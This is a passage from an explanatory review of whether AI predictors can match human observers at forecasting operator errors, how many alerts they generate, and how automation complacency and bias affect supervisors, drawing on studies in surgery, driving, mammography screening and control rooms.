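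The program represented each action as a table. A column listed which objects were touching, where they were relative to one another and how they were moving, and a new column began whenever any of this changed. The program named the action once its columns matched one action much better than the other nine. The score was the share of the action that the observer did not need to see:

P = (1 − column at which the observer decides / total number of columns) × 100%

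The table for cutting had 13 columns. The program recognised the action at the fifth column, and people recognised it on average just after the sixth. Over all ten actions, the program could skip the last 45.6% of the columns, while people could skip the last 37%.

The test measured how early the actions were predicted, rather than how accurately, and its conditions favored the program. The simulation gave the program the exact positions of the cubes, whereas people had to judge them by eye. The program could also identify an action at the first cue that ruled out the other nine, while people usually seemed to wait for several cues to agree. Waiting is unnecessary with only ten possible actions, but Ziaeetabar and colleagues suggest that it may be a sensible habit in ordinary life, where an observer has to consider far more possibilities.

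People did better than the machine in a small experiment by Wang, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *A Study of Comfortability between Interactive AI and Human*. Thirteen participants sat in front of a camera and mimed using a tool, such as a marker or a pair of scissors, and either a neural network or a hidden human observer guessed which of five tools they meant. The human observer was right 88.9% of the time and the network 64.0%. Each participant mimed four tools, so the percentages correspond to 24 correct guesses out of 27 and 16 out of 25. The two also judged different gestures, and both were identifying what someone was miming, not forecasting what they would do next. Wang and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people felt comfortable with a machine that guesses their intentions. (Mostly they did.)

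A more recent comparison also favours people, though over AI systems with no specific training for the task. *NightSteps* (Takken and You, 2026) cut night-time dashcam footage from six cities into two-second clips, each ending just as a pedestrian either stepped into the road or did not. Five licensed drivers and two general-purpose chatbots judged the same 115 clips.

| | Accuracy | Share of crossings predicted | Share of "will cross" predictions that were right |
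|---|---|---|---|
| Five drivers, average | 88.2% | 85.6% | 75.5% |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 79.1% | 65.6% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.0% | 53.1% | 35.4% |
| Always "will not cross" | 72.2% | 0% | – |

Always answering "will not cross" is more accurate than Gemini because only 32 of the 115 pedestrians crossed. Specialised models have had the same problem. In *Coupling Intent and Action for Pedestrian Crossing Behavior Prediction* (2021), always giving the more common answer was more accurate than the trained model on two standard sets of daytime footage. The drivers in Takken and You's test clearly did better than a constant answer, but it is not known whether they would beat a model trained on night-time crossings. Predicting what a pedestrian seen for two seconds will do is also very different from predicting what an operator will do after a supervisor has watched them all afternoon.

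### Surgeons watching surgeons

The closest thing to a fair test comes from surgery. Pangal, Kugener and colleagues (2022), in *Expert surgeons and deep learning models can predict the outcome*, used videos of surgeons trying to stop the bleeding from a torn carotid artery. The surgeons were practising on cadaver heads pumped with artificial blood, and had five minutes before the simulated patient died. Four neurosurgeons who teach how to manage this injury watched the first minute of each of 20 videos and predicted whether the surgeon would succeed. A neural network trained on 127 other videos did the same.

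Here the observers were experts, they were given the same minute of video as the network, and the outcome did not depend on anyone's opinion. The network was right in 17 of 20 cases (85%), and the experts were right in 55 of their 80 predictions (69%). Always predicting success would have given the correct answer in 11 of the 20 cases (55%).

Pangal and colleagues report that the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.12), and even that p-value may overstate the evidence. The four experts disagreed with one another only once in 80 predictions, so they amounted to one opinion repeated four times. If they are counted as one, the network was right and the experts wrong in four cases, and the reverse was true in one. Five tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly 37.5% of the time.

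Most of the network's lead also came from the operations that went well. It recognised all 11 successes, while the experts recognised about nine on average. Of the nine failures, the network predicted six and each expert predicted five. An observer wants a predictor mainly for the failures, and the network was only slightly better at predicting those. It looks more useful for predicting blood loss. In the 10 cases where more than 500 ml was lost, the network predicted this 8 times, while the experts did so in 19 of their 40 predictions. Again, the difference was not significant (p = 0.09).

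The network had some advantages too. Besides the video, it received hand-made labels showing which instruments were visible in each frame. The researchers drew the test videos at random from 147 attempts by 75 surgeons, so the network had probably trained on other attempts by some of the people in the test. The experts saw three example videos beforehand.

The experts' confidence was a fair guide to their accuracy. They were right 88% of the time when they rated their confidence five out of five, and 53% of the time otherwise, close to a coin toss. Pangal and colleagues calculate that the experts and the network together could have got 18 out of 20 cases right, with the network settling the doubtful ones. But at least one of the two was right in only 18 cases, so this figure assumes that the correct prediction would have been chosen whenever they disagreed.

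We have found no study comparing AI and human predictions of operators in a working control room, cockpit or moving vehicle, though one may exist. Studies of AI predictions alone rarely take place in these settings either. The 34 air traffic control studies that Aich and colleagues reviewed were mostly small and run in simulators, and their results varied too much to pool. A comparison on the road would be feasible. In *Observer Rated Sleepiness and Real Road Driving* (Anund, Fors and colleagues, 2013), observers sat in the back of a car on a motorway and rated how sleepy 24 drivers were, while instruments recorded the drivers' blinks and their driving. Researchers could have tested a program using the same recordings against the observers, for instance at predicting which drivers would drift out of their lane in the next few minutes.

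### Why a model cannot beat its own raters

Many AI systems that make predictions about human operators learn from human judgements. In *Drowsiness Classification in Young Drivers Based on Facial Near-Infrared Images*, five people rated drivers' drowsiness from videos of the drivers' faces, and a neural network learned from those ratings. The Observable Readiness Index works similarly. A model trained this way may be better than its raters at spotting a drowsy driver, but testing it against their ratings cannot show whether it is.

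Suppose raters watch 100 drivers, 20 of whom are drowsy. They identify 15 of the 20 and wrongly mark five alert drivers as drowsy, so they are wrong about ten drivers. Because the test measures agreement with the raters, a perfect drowsiness detector would score 90%, while a model that copied the raters, mistakes included, would score 100%. No model can score higher than the raters themselves would on this test.

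A model can predict operators better than an individual rater does. If one rater is harsh on Mondays and another is lenient with young drivers, their average will be steadier than either, and a model trained on the average may come closer to it than any single rater does. The model might also come closer to the truth, because averaging cancels some of the raters' errors, though not the ones they all share.

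*Computer-vision based analysis of the neurosurgical scene*, a review of software that analyses videos of brain surgery, warns that readers tend to mistake 100% accuracy for human performance. Accuracy measures agreement with labels that experts produced under controlled conditions, often with time to look twice. A working surgeon might score well below 100% against the same labels, so we can't tell whether a model that scores 85% is better or worse than the surgeon without testing both.

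Observers' ratings are still reasonable training data when nothing better is available. Uchiyama, Sawai and colleagues (2023), in *Convergent validity of video-based observer rating of drowsiness*, found that video-based ratings of drowsiness in 17 people correlated with those people's own reports, brain activity and driving. To find out whether the model or the rater is more accurate, researchers need an outcome that neither supplied, such as a collision, a missed alarm or a takeover that went badly.

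### What a fair comparison needs

In the van control room, a fair test would start by recording what the drivers did and what happened to the vans. Experienced supervisors and the predictor would then judge the same stretches of driving, each answering at the same point, say thirty seconds before the possible error. A supervisor who answers yes or no is hard to compare with a predictor that gives a probability, because the predictor can catch more errors simply by using a lower threshold. The researchers should therefore set the threshold so that the predictor raises as many false alarms as the supervisors do, then count the errors each catches.

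It is hard to give supervisors and the predictor the same information. If the supervisors see only the video feeds and the predictor also gets heart rate and steering data, the predictor may win only because it has better data. But supervisors on duty know things that no sensor records, such as which driver has a new baby, and they can ask drivers whether they are all right. A test with identical information shows which side interprets the evidence better. A manager deciding whether to hand some of the monitoring to the predictor also needs a test in which each side has the information it would have at work.

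The drivers in the test should be new to the predictor, as they were in Du and colleagues' test. Whether they should also be new to the supervisors depends on the workplace. Where the same six drivers come in every day, knowing them is part of the supervisor's skill, so it would be fair to compare the supervisor with a predictor trained on those six, as long as the manager does not expect the predictor to do as well when a new driver replaces one of them.

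As with the takeover models, a predictor can do well by recognising which jobs are difficult rather than which operators are struggling. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) examined this problem in programs that forecast whether an AI agent will fail at a task. Researchers commonly score such programs by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that the program assigns a higher risk of failure to a randomly chosen failed run than to a randomly chosen successful one. In more than 99.93% of these pairs in the paper's data, the two runs came from different agents or different tasks.

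An example shows why the share is so high. If one agent attempts each of 1,000 tasks four times, failing twice and succeeding twice, its 2,000 failures and 2,000 successes form four million pairs. Each task contributes only four pairs of its own, so just 4,000 pairs, or 0.1%, compare runs of the same task. If tasks varied enough in difficulty, a program could therefore score high using difficulty alone, even if it couldn't tell a run that was going wrong from one that was going well on the same task.

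The remedy is to compare failed and successful runs of the same task by the same agent. For the vans, that would mean comparing the times a driver took an awkward corner badly with the times the same driver took it well. A supervisor already knows that the corner is awkward, but would benefit from a predictor that could detect whether this driver was about to get it wrong today.

Finally, the test should include conditions that the predictor did not train on. The best daytime models of pedestrian crossing that Takken and You cite are about 90% accurate. But one of the two standard sets of footage behind those figures contains no night-time clips and the other has 3 out of 347, so the figures can't be used to judge how the models would do after dark. People may adapt more easily, since even drivers new to a city have driven at night, but their accuracy can still drop. Kandul's participants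 had watched and flown the same spaceship on the same moon, and a different style of flying lowered their accuracy by eight to ten percentage points.

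## Does a good prediction lighten the observer's load?

A predictor saves work by changing the supervisor's job from watching feeds, which takes the whole shift whether or not anything happens, to answering alerts. The time saved depends on how many alerts there are and how long each one takes. Even a fairly accurate predictor can raise more alerts than one person can handle.

### What alerts cost

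Suppose the predictor in the van control room scores 10,000 thirty-second intervals of driving, and 50 of them end in a serious error, a base rate of 0.5%. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the predictor flags 45 of the 50 errors, but it also flags 995 of the 9,950 normal intervals. The supervisor receives 1,040 alerts, of which only 45 (4.3%) are correct.

In general,

alerts = N × [b × s + (1 − b) × f]

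where N is the number of intervals, b the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate. When failures are rare, almost all the alerts come from the second term. Perfect sensitivity would add only five alerts in this example, while halving the false-alarm rate would remove about 500. Rarer errors would barely reduce the work either: with 5 errors instead of 50, the supervisor would still get about 1,004 alerts.

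Six vans cover 10,000 intervals in just under 14 hours, so an alert arrives every 48 seconds on average. If the supervisor can check each one in 20 seconds, alerts take up 42% of the shift. If each check takes a minute, they require more than 17 hours of work, which is longer than the shift. A minute is quite plausible, because the supervisor has to work out what has been happening on a feed they weren't watching.

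Raising the alarm threshold cuts the number of alerts but lets more errors through. The table assumes the predictor's scores for normal and failing intervals follow two bell curves of equal width, with their centres far enough apart to give the 90% and 10% figures above.

| False-alarm rate | Sensitivity | Alerts | Share that are real | Errors missed | Share of shift, at 20 seconds per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
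| 30% | 98% | 3,034 | 1.6% | 1 | 121% |
| 10% | 90% | 1,040 | 4.3% | 5 | 42% |
| 5% | 82% | 539 | 7.6% | 9 | 22% |
| 1% | 59% | 129 | 23% | 20 | 5% |

Moving from the bottom row to the 10% row adds about 60 alerts for each extra error flagged. Going on to 30% adds about 500 per extra error, and one supervisor could no longer answer all the alerts. The supervisor's spare time therefore depends heavily on how many missed errors the manager will accept.

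### Alerts about human operators

The most direct test of this kind of offloading comes from MIT, where researchers turned the semi-Markov models in Boussemart's thesis into alerts for a supervisor. Castonia (2010) describes the experiment in a master's thesis. Each participant did a secondary task while supervising three operators who directed simulated unmanned vehicles. Participants had either the operators' screens alone or the screens plus a decision-support display.

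The display showed how often the operator had been using the controls and how accurately the model had been predicting their actions. It also forecast the model's accuracy in the near future, with a grey band for uncertainty and a threshold for alerts. Falling accuracy meant the operator was behaving unusually, and the supervisor had to decide whether to press an intervention button.

When alerts came one at a time, supervisors made more accurate decisions, made fewer wrong interventions and responded faster with the display than without it. When several alerts came at once, supervisors with the display still made fewer wrong interventions, but they were no more accurate overall and responded no faster.

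The experiment did not show that the display reduced the supervisors' workload. Castonia reports that it was "not shown to increase" mental workload, as measured by the secondary task. In *The Design of a HSMM-Based Operator State Modeling Display*, Castonia, Boussemart and Cummings (2010) make the stronger claim that, in preliminary results for simultaneous alerts, the display had no effect on workload. Supervisors made better decisions with the display, but for about the same effort, perhaps because they still had three screens to watch and now had several graphs to read as well. Some participants said afterwards that they found the graphs hard to understand.

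Boussemart suggests that results with simultaneous alerts may have been weaker because supervisors were biased against intervening without an alert. Boussemart also notes that the method needs operators who use their controls fairly often. Someone watching a nuclear plant at full power may not touch a control for hours, so the model would have almost no input in the jobs where supervision is most tedious. Body sensors or eye tracking would have to supply the data instead.

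### AI support in a control room

In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) tested a different division of work in the simulated formaldehyde plant described earlier. Participants ran the plant themselves, so the AI system forecast faults in the process rather than another person's mistakes. The experiment is still informative because much of a control-room operator's work is watching automatic equipment and stepping in when it fails.

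The comparison involved 47 chemical engineering students in two groups. Both groups had alarms and on-screen procedures, but one also had a suggestion box that named the likely cause of a fault, sometimes before the alarm sounded, and listed the steps to take. A probabilistic model of the plant diagnosed the fault and gave a safe range for each setting. A reinforcement-learning program, trained by trial and error in simulation, then proposed an exact value. If that value fell outside the safe range, the box displayed only the range.

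Students with the suggestion box reacted and recovered faster, set off fewer alarms and followed the correct procedure more accurately. They also rated their workload lower on average, but the difference in overall NASA-TLX score was not significant, and of the six individual ratings, only frustration differed significantly between the groups. The supported group had slower pulses and smaller pupils, which suggest less effort, but higher skin conductance, which usually suggests more stress.

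According to the paper's abstract, the support increased situation awareness, but in the results the supported students scored lower on it, both on a questionnaire after each run and on questions about the plant during the run. They spent more of their time looking at the suggestions and less at the procedures, and they opened fewer displays of the plant. The plant ended up in about the same condition in both groups, so the faster work did not clearly prevent more accidents.

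The support was least useful in the hardest scenario, where the reactor overheated amid a flood of alarms. There, the supported group's accuracy fell and its workload ratings rose. The reactor needed constant adjustment, and the students struggled to follow the recommendations while dealing with the alarms. Checking the advice also took effort. Students who thought it important to verify the suggestions opened more displays and looked at each point for longer, so a recommendation saves them less work than it saves someone who accepts it unchecked.

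Abbas and colleagues also cite a more favourable 2012 experiment by Hsieh and colleagues, in which software helped 32 graduate students identify the right procedure for an abnormal event in a nuclear plant. The software cut both errors and decision time by 25% and reduced mental workload. Choosing a procedure is a short, well-defined task with a right answer, so it is easier to hand over to software than hours of monitoring.

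Mancuso and colleagues (2025) describe a similar trade-off across control-room research, in which less automation helps people stay aware of what is happening but demands more of them. One of the paper's two sources for this claim is Abbas and colleagues, so it adds less support than an independent finding would.

### Predicting the observer instead

Observers also waste effort by stepping in when nothing is wrong. In *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018) tried to reduce these interventions by predicting when the supervisor would get worried, so that the robots could stay out of situations that looked dangerous but weren't.

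Twelve people first practised steering a simulated robot, then watched robots drive towards obstacles and marked the point at which they would intervene. The researchers had a set of candidate models of how sharply a supervisor might think the robot could turn. Each model gives every position and heading a safety value, V, which falls as a crash becomes harder to avoid. They assumed that a person means to intervene at some fixed value μ but does so with random error:

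V(xᵢ) ~ Normal(μ, σ²)

Here xᵢ is the robot's position and heading at the i-th intervention, and σ measures how much the person's timing varies. The best estimate of μ is the average value at the points where the person intervened. The researchers chose the model that made those points most likely and programmed the robots to turn away once they reached that person's μ.

In the final test, robots crossed a screen with ten obstacles and failed to detect an obstacle 20% of the time. The supervisor had to spot these failures and remove the obstacle, and each removal carried half the points penalty of a crash. Supervisors made 12.54 needless interventions per trial with standard robots, which turned as late as they safely could, and 7.31 with robots fitted to the supervisor's own judgement. The model had predicted a reduction of about this size. Of 440 interventions in the earlier stage, 397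 happened where a standard robot would have carried on, but only 220 where a fitted robot would have.

The fitted robots also make each intervention more informative. If a robot that has detected an obstacle always turns before the supervisor starts to worry, one that keeps going past that point has probably missed the obstacle. With standard robots, the supervisor can't tell a late turn from no turn until it is almost too late to intervene.

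However, a much simpler method, in which robots treated every obstacle as twice its real size, did at least as well. These robots caused only 4.68 needless interventions per trial, although the difference from the fitted robots was not statistically significant. They generally took longer detours, but participants did not clearly prefer either kind of robot. The fitted robots did not significantly increase trust either. McPherson and colleagues reasonably treat fewer needless interventions as a sign of lower cognitive load, but they did not measure load separately, and a supervisor who intervenes less might still be watching just as hard.

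Better information can have a similar effect without changing how the vehicle moves. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* studied people overseeing an automated vehicle and found that a visual alert showing the system's state reduced unnecessary interventions. The paper attributes this to reassurance, since people in charge of a machine feel some pressure to act, and the alert showed them they could leave it alone.

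### Randomised evidence from mammograms

The largest trial of offloading was a Swedish breast-cancer screening trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI). It randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard practice, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, a program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and highlighted suspicious areas. One radiologist read the scans scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, according to AusDoc's article for Australian doctors, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

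Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the control group, a reduction of 44.2%. That is about 1.15 readings per woman instead of 2.07. Radiologists in the AI group also found more cancers, 338 against 262, with almost the same false-positive rate.

Finding out what the screening had missed took longer. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, either before the next round or within two years of a woman's last screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

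AusDoc's headline presents this as a 12% cut, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports fewer missed cancers. Both describe the counts fairly, roughly 82 with AI support and 93 without, but a difference that small could easily be chance. The researchers set out to show that AI support was no more than 20% worse, and it met that standard because the top of the confidence interval is below 1.20. The evidence on sensitivity is stronger. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it (p = 0.031), and in both groups 98.5% of women without cancer got a clear result.

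This is good evidence that a risk score can safely remove a large amount of human work. It does not show that alerts can replace watching, because a radiologist still read every scan. ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* explains that the saving came from dropping the second reader on low-risk scans. The equivalent in the van control room would be having two supervisors who normally watch every feed, and using the predictor to let one of them skip the safer-looking ones. If there is only one supervisor, who looks only at flagged feeds, nobody checks the rest.

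A radiologist can also safely take another minute to study a mammogram, compare it with an earlier scan or ask a colleague, whereas a van keeps moving while the supervisor works out what the alert is about. The 44.2% is based on the number of readings, so it doesn't measure whether each reading became harder or more tiring.

### Alarm fatigue

People who hear many false alarms tend to respond more slowly, and may silence the alarms or ignore them. Hospital staff call this alarm fatigue, and patient monitors often cause it by sounding when nobody needs to act. Centralised monitoring could concentrate the problem. According to AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, more hospitals now display fetal heart rates at a central station in the labour ward instead of relying on a monitor at each bedside. A central station can spare staff many trips to check on patients, but it also brings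 all their alarms to one place.

False alarms are also a problem in industrial plants. In *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) cite the official report on the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which found that false alarms were prevalent there. They were only part of what went wrong, as the report also found outdated procedures and operators who did not follow them correctly.

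In the van example, the supervisor gets about 22 false alarms for each real one. If they tire of this and ignore a third of all alerts at random, they respond to only 30 of the 50 errors, even though the predictor flags 45. With a threshold high enough to cut the false-alarm rate to 1%, the predictor would still flag about 30 errors, and the supervisor would have 129 alerts to answer instead of nearly 700. A manager who chooses a low threshold for safety may therefore catch no more errors than with a much higher one, while giving the supervisor far more work.

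When 96% of alerts are false, dismissing any particular one is usually correct, and a supervisor with five other vans to think about may have good reasons to do it. Telling staff to take every alert seriously doesn't change those odds, but a predictor with fewer false alarms would.

### Too little to do

A predictor that rarely raises alerts creates the opposite problem. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the supervisor gets an alert about every six and a half minutes, but with a better predictor, hours might pass between alerts. The supervisor is still responsible for the vans during that time, so they can't really rest or do other demanding work. If the underload theories of vigilance are right, their attention will drift. A workload questionnaire may not reveal this, because a supervisor who has stopped following the vans can honestly report that the job has become easier.

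Rietveld (2024), in a thesis at Delft, explains that train drivers find it hard to stay alert largely because their tasks are few and monotonous. Railway companies have become interested in eye-based systems that monitor the driver's alertness, so the lack of work has created a demand for more monitoring. New technology of this kind has often met resistance in the industry, including strikes. Control room managers could likewise add a second predictor to check whether the supervisor was still paying attention to the first, and they could meet similar resistance.

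### More operators for each observer

Employers may fill the time saved with more work for the observer. If alerts from six vans take up 42% of a supervisor's shift, a manager can assign twelve vans and still expect the supervisor to be free for about a sixth of it. The company then spends less on its control room, but the supervisor is busier than the predictor's designers intended.

Automation is often meant to let one person oversee many machines. McPherson and colleagues imagine a single driver managing a fleet of delivery robots and taking control only for the last stretch. *A Dynamic and High-Precision Method for Scenario-Based HRA Synthetic Data Collection* (2025) describes a nuclear control room where each reactor operator controls two or more reactors and one shift supervisor coordinates the whole room. That arrangement comes from the design of a plant with several small reactors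 and is not evidence that software freed up anyone's time, but it does show that even a cautious industry will consider such ratios.

Average workload is a poor guide to how many operators one person can supervise, because alerts aren't evenly spaced. If they arrive at random and each takes 20 seconds to check, then with six vans there is about a 34% chance that another alert will arrive before the supervisor has finished checking the first. With twelve vans, the chance is about 56%. Real alerts would probably overlap more often, since heavy rain or a failing network can affect every van at once.

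Castonia's supervisors were faster and more accurate with the display only when they had one alert to deal with at a time. Adding operators makes this less common, unless the program holds back less urgent alerts while the supervisor is busy. Adding operators also increases the number of unflagged errors. At the same sensitivity, a supervisor with twelve vans has twice as many unflagged errors to find as one with six, and less than a third as much time to look for them after dealing with alerts.

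## Does the observer still catch what the prediction misses?

In the 10,000-interval example, the predictor flags 45 of the 50 serious errors. The other five are among the 8,960 intervals with low scores, and only the supervisor can catch them. Whether the supervisor does depends on how often they still look at low-scoring feeds, and on whether they believe the feed or the score when the two disagree.

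### Complacency and automation bias

Suppose the predictor gives van two a low score. One supervisor hasn't looked at the van for ten minutes, because low scores are nearly always right. This may be *automation complacency*, which means checking too little. Another supervisor does look and sees the van drifting towards the kerb, but concludes from the low score that the driver has it under control. This is *automation bias*, which means following an aid's output over other available evidence.

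Both supervisors fail to act because the predictor raised no alert, which is an *error of omission*. An *error of commission* means acting on a wrong alert, for instance by stopping a van on a fast road when the driver was doing nothing wrong. A supervisor can make this second error through bias, by trusting the alert over what the feed plainly shows, or through complacency, by never checking the feed.

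Complacency and bias need different remedies. A complacent supervisor needs a reason to look at van two, while a biased one has already looked and needs a reason to trust what they saw.

### When the automation never changes

The classic evidence for complacency comes from a flight simulation on a desktop computer. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 people. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described what appears to be the first experiment, with 24 people.

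Participants steered with a joystick and balanced fuel between tanks while software monitored four gauges for faults. There were 16 faults in every ten minutes. When the software detected one, a red light came on and the software fixed it within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had shifted and press a key.

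For half the participants, the software caught the same number of faults in every ten-minute block, 14 of 16 for some people and 9 of 16 for the rest. For the other half, it alternated between 14 and 9. People with the alternating software caught more than 80% of its misses after the fourth block, while people with the constant software continued to catch far fewer. The gap became substantial within about 20 minutes. The researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes to simulate a total breakdown, and the constant group improved but still caught fewer faults than the alternating group.

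The researchers had told everyone to concentrate on steering and fuel, which would encourage some neglect of the gauges. But they had also said that the software was not fully reliable and that participants had to catch the faults it missed. Both groups heard the same instructions and had been about equally good at watching the gauges by hand, so neither the instructions nor earlier skill explains the difference between them. Oddly, people in the constant group did about as badly when the software missed seven faults per block as when it missed two. With only about six people at each level, though, a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected.

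When watching the gauges was their only task, people caught the software's misses very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. They were able to see the faults but overlooked them when they had other things to do. A manager who fills a supervisor's spare time with other work recreates the conditions under which complacency appeared. The single-task result may also overstate how well people would do in a real control room, because the sessions lasted half an hour and faults were far more common than serious driving errors are.

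In 2010, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and argued that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. In their account, a complacent observer is attending to other tasks, while a biased observer may have the right feed on the screen but see little need to take in and weigh the other evidence because the aid has already given an answer. They conclude that both problems affect experts as well as beginners, that simple practice does not cure complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. If they are right, telling the supervisor to stay alert is a weak safeguard.

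### Misses are harder to catch than false alarms

*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments on how people cope with different kinds of error by an aid. Online workers searched cloudy grey images for a T among similar shapes with off-centre crossbars. In four of the experiments, a blue box marked what a machine-learning program had supposedly identified as a T. The researchers placed the boxes themselves so they could control when a box marked the wrong shape (a false alarm) and when a T was left unmarked (a miss).

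Without any boxes, 37 people found about 74% of the Ts. In the second experiment, 208 people worked with programs of varying accuracy. These are the results for three of the six levels:

| Accuracy of the program | People's accuracy when it raised a false alarm | People's accuracy when it missed a T |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 94% | 66% |
| 80% | 97% | 67% |
| 90% | 89% | 52% |

All the figures in the last column are below 74%, so people who had the program were less likely to find a T it had missed than people who worked without it. The true gap may be wider, because the second experiment admitted only workers with a record of high-quality work and the first did not. The 52% is a rough figure because each person at that level saw only four such images.

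The program still helped overall. People judged 80% of the images correctly without it, 87% with a program that was right half the time, and 97% with one that was right 95% of the time. The extra misses were few compared with the Ts it marked that people would otherwise have overlooked.

Response times in the third experiment suggest why the two kinds of error differ. People who accepted a false alarm answered faster than people who rejected it, presumably because they hadn't examined the shape in the box. Many of the people who overlooked an unmarked T must have searched for it, because they took about as long as people who found it. A false alarm shows the observer where to look, but when the prediction misses a target, the observer has to search the whole image, or all six feeds in the control room.

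False alarms may help keep people alert. With a 90% accurate program, people found 44% of the Ts it missed when two-thirds of its errors were false alarms and 26% when one-third were, although the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). A manager who cuts false alarms to spare the supervisor might therefore also make the supervisor a little less alert.

Instructions helped only modestly, but more than Parasuraman and Manzey's review would suggest. People who were simply reminded to classify every image correctly found 20% to 30% of the Ts the program missed, depending on its accuracy. (These workers had not passed the stricter screening.) A general warning to look out for the program's errors raised this to between 35% and 41%. Stressing the importance of images without a T worked about as well or better, at 36% to 51%, apparently because it made people search images that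 had no box. A specific warning about missed Ts had almost no effect. Even with the best instructions, people overlooked about half or more of the Ts the program missed.

The workers earned a flat two dollars and got no feedback, so they had little reason to search hard, whereas a van supervisor has much more at stake.

### Physicians and a failing diagnostic system

Physicians should also care about getting the answer right, and they have relevant training. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 of them, including 18 final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with an AI system's recommendation for each. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its recommendations so that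 its accuracy fell over time. It was right about 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten, and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the sound and the picture of the sound wave came from different recordings, which gave the physicians a further clue.

Half the participants saw the recommendation before they classified the recording. The other half had to give their own answer first and could then revise it. The researchers expected answering first to help, because people who have already committed to an answer should be more likely to notice a bad recommendation.

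Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The system was wrong about every recording in the last block, so the 42% of answers that were wrong matched the system's. Anyone who had realized this could have scored 100% in that block by contradicting it. The second group's answers before seeing the recommendation stayed about as accurate throughout, so the recordings had not become harder. In the first block, physicians with the system did worse than the system alone. In the other three, they did better than the system but worse than physicians without it.

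Only six of the 48 participants reported noticing that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether anything had changed, the number rose to 18.

Answering first did not help overall, and in the last block the group that answered first was less accurate, at 52% against 65%. The gap between the groups changed significantly across blocks (p = 0.037). Still, the last block had only ten recordings and a very strange kind of failure, so the result is better evidence that answering first doesn't help than that it does harm. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians doubted themselves instead of the system. The physicians' confidence in their initial answers fell sooner than their trust in the system's recommendations. A physician who has been told that a system is 96% accurate, and who keeps disagreeing with it, might well doubt their own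 hearing.

Systems rarely drop from 90% to 0% within 40 cases, and ten recordings at each level gave the physicians little time to notice the decline. But the physicians listened to every recording. A supervisor who relies on a predictor to monitor the feeds mostly sees the ones it flags, and so has even less chance of discovering what it misses.

People do better when spotting a decline is explicitly their job. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which 60 people used an automated aid to inspect smartphone screens for scratches. Participants pressed a "Failure" button if they thought the aid had become less reliable than in training. After 100 screens, a typical participant had an even chance of having pressed the button if the aid's accuracy had dropped about 2.5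 percentage points from 75%, or about 4.6 points from 90%.

It would be easy to read this as complacency about the better aid, but the fitted curves suggest something more sensible:

| Drop in the aid's accuracy | Chance of a report if the aid started at 75% | Chance of a report if the aid started at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

People with the better aid waited for more evidence and raised far fewer false complaints. By the time the drop reached ten points, they were at least as likely to have reported it as people with the worse aid.

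### Why the two misses go together

A serious error escapes only if the predictor and the observer both miss it:

P(undetected failure) = P(predictor misses) × P(observer misses | predictor silent)

The vertical bar means "given that". The observer's ordinary miss rate can be used as the second factor only if the two misses are independent, so that the supervisor is no more likely to miss an error that the predictor has missed than any other error. In that case, a supervisor who misses 30% of errors when working alone (and catches 70%) would leave 10% × 30% = 3% of errors missed by both, or 1.5 of the 50.

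However, some cases are hard for both people and machines. In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) examined this problem in cancer screening, where a person and a computer tool may fail on the same X-ray films. In the control room, glare on a camera might hide a hazard from both the supervisor and a predictor that uses the same feed.

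Suppose 40 of the 50 errors are easy to spot and 10 are hard. The predictor catches 39 easy errors and 6 hard ones, 45 in all, so four of the five it misses are hard. The supervisor alone would catch 32 easy errors and 3 hard ones, 35 in all, or 70%. Even a supervisor who watches as carefully as ever will therefore miss about three of the five errors the predictor misses, twice the 1.5 expected from simply applying the supervisor's overall 30% miss rate to them.

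The lack of an alert also changes how the supervisor watches. They may look less often, as people using software with constant reliability seem to have done in the 1993 study, or let a reassuring score influence how they interpret an ambiguous movement. Errors are rarer in the unflagged intervals, which makes them harder to spot.

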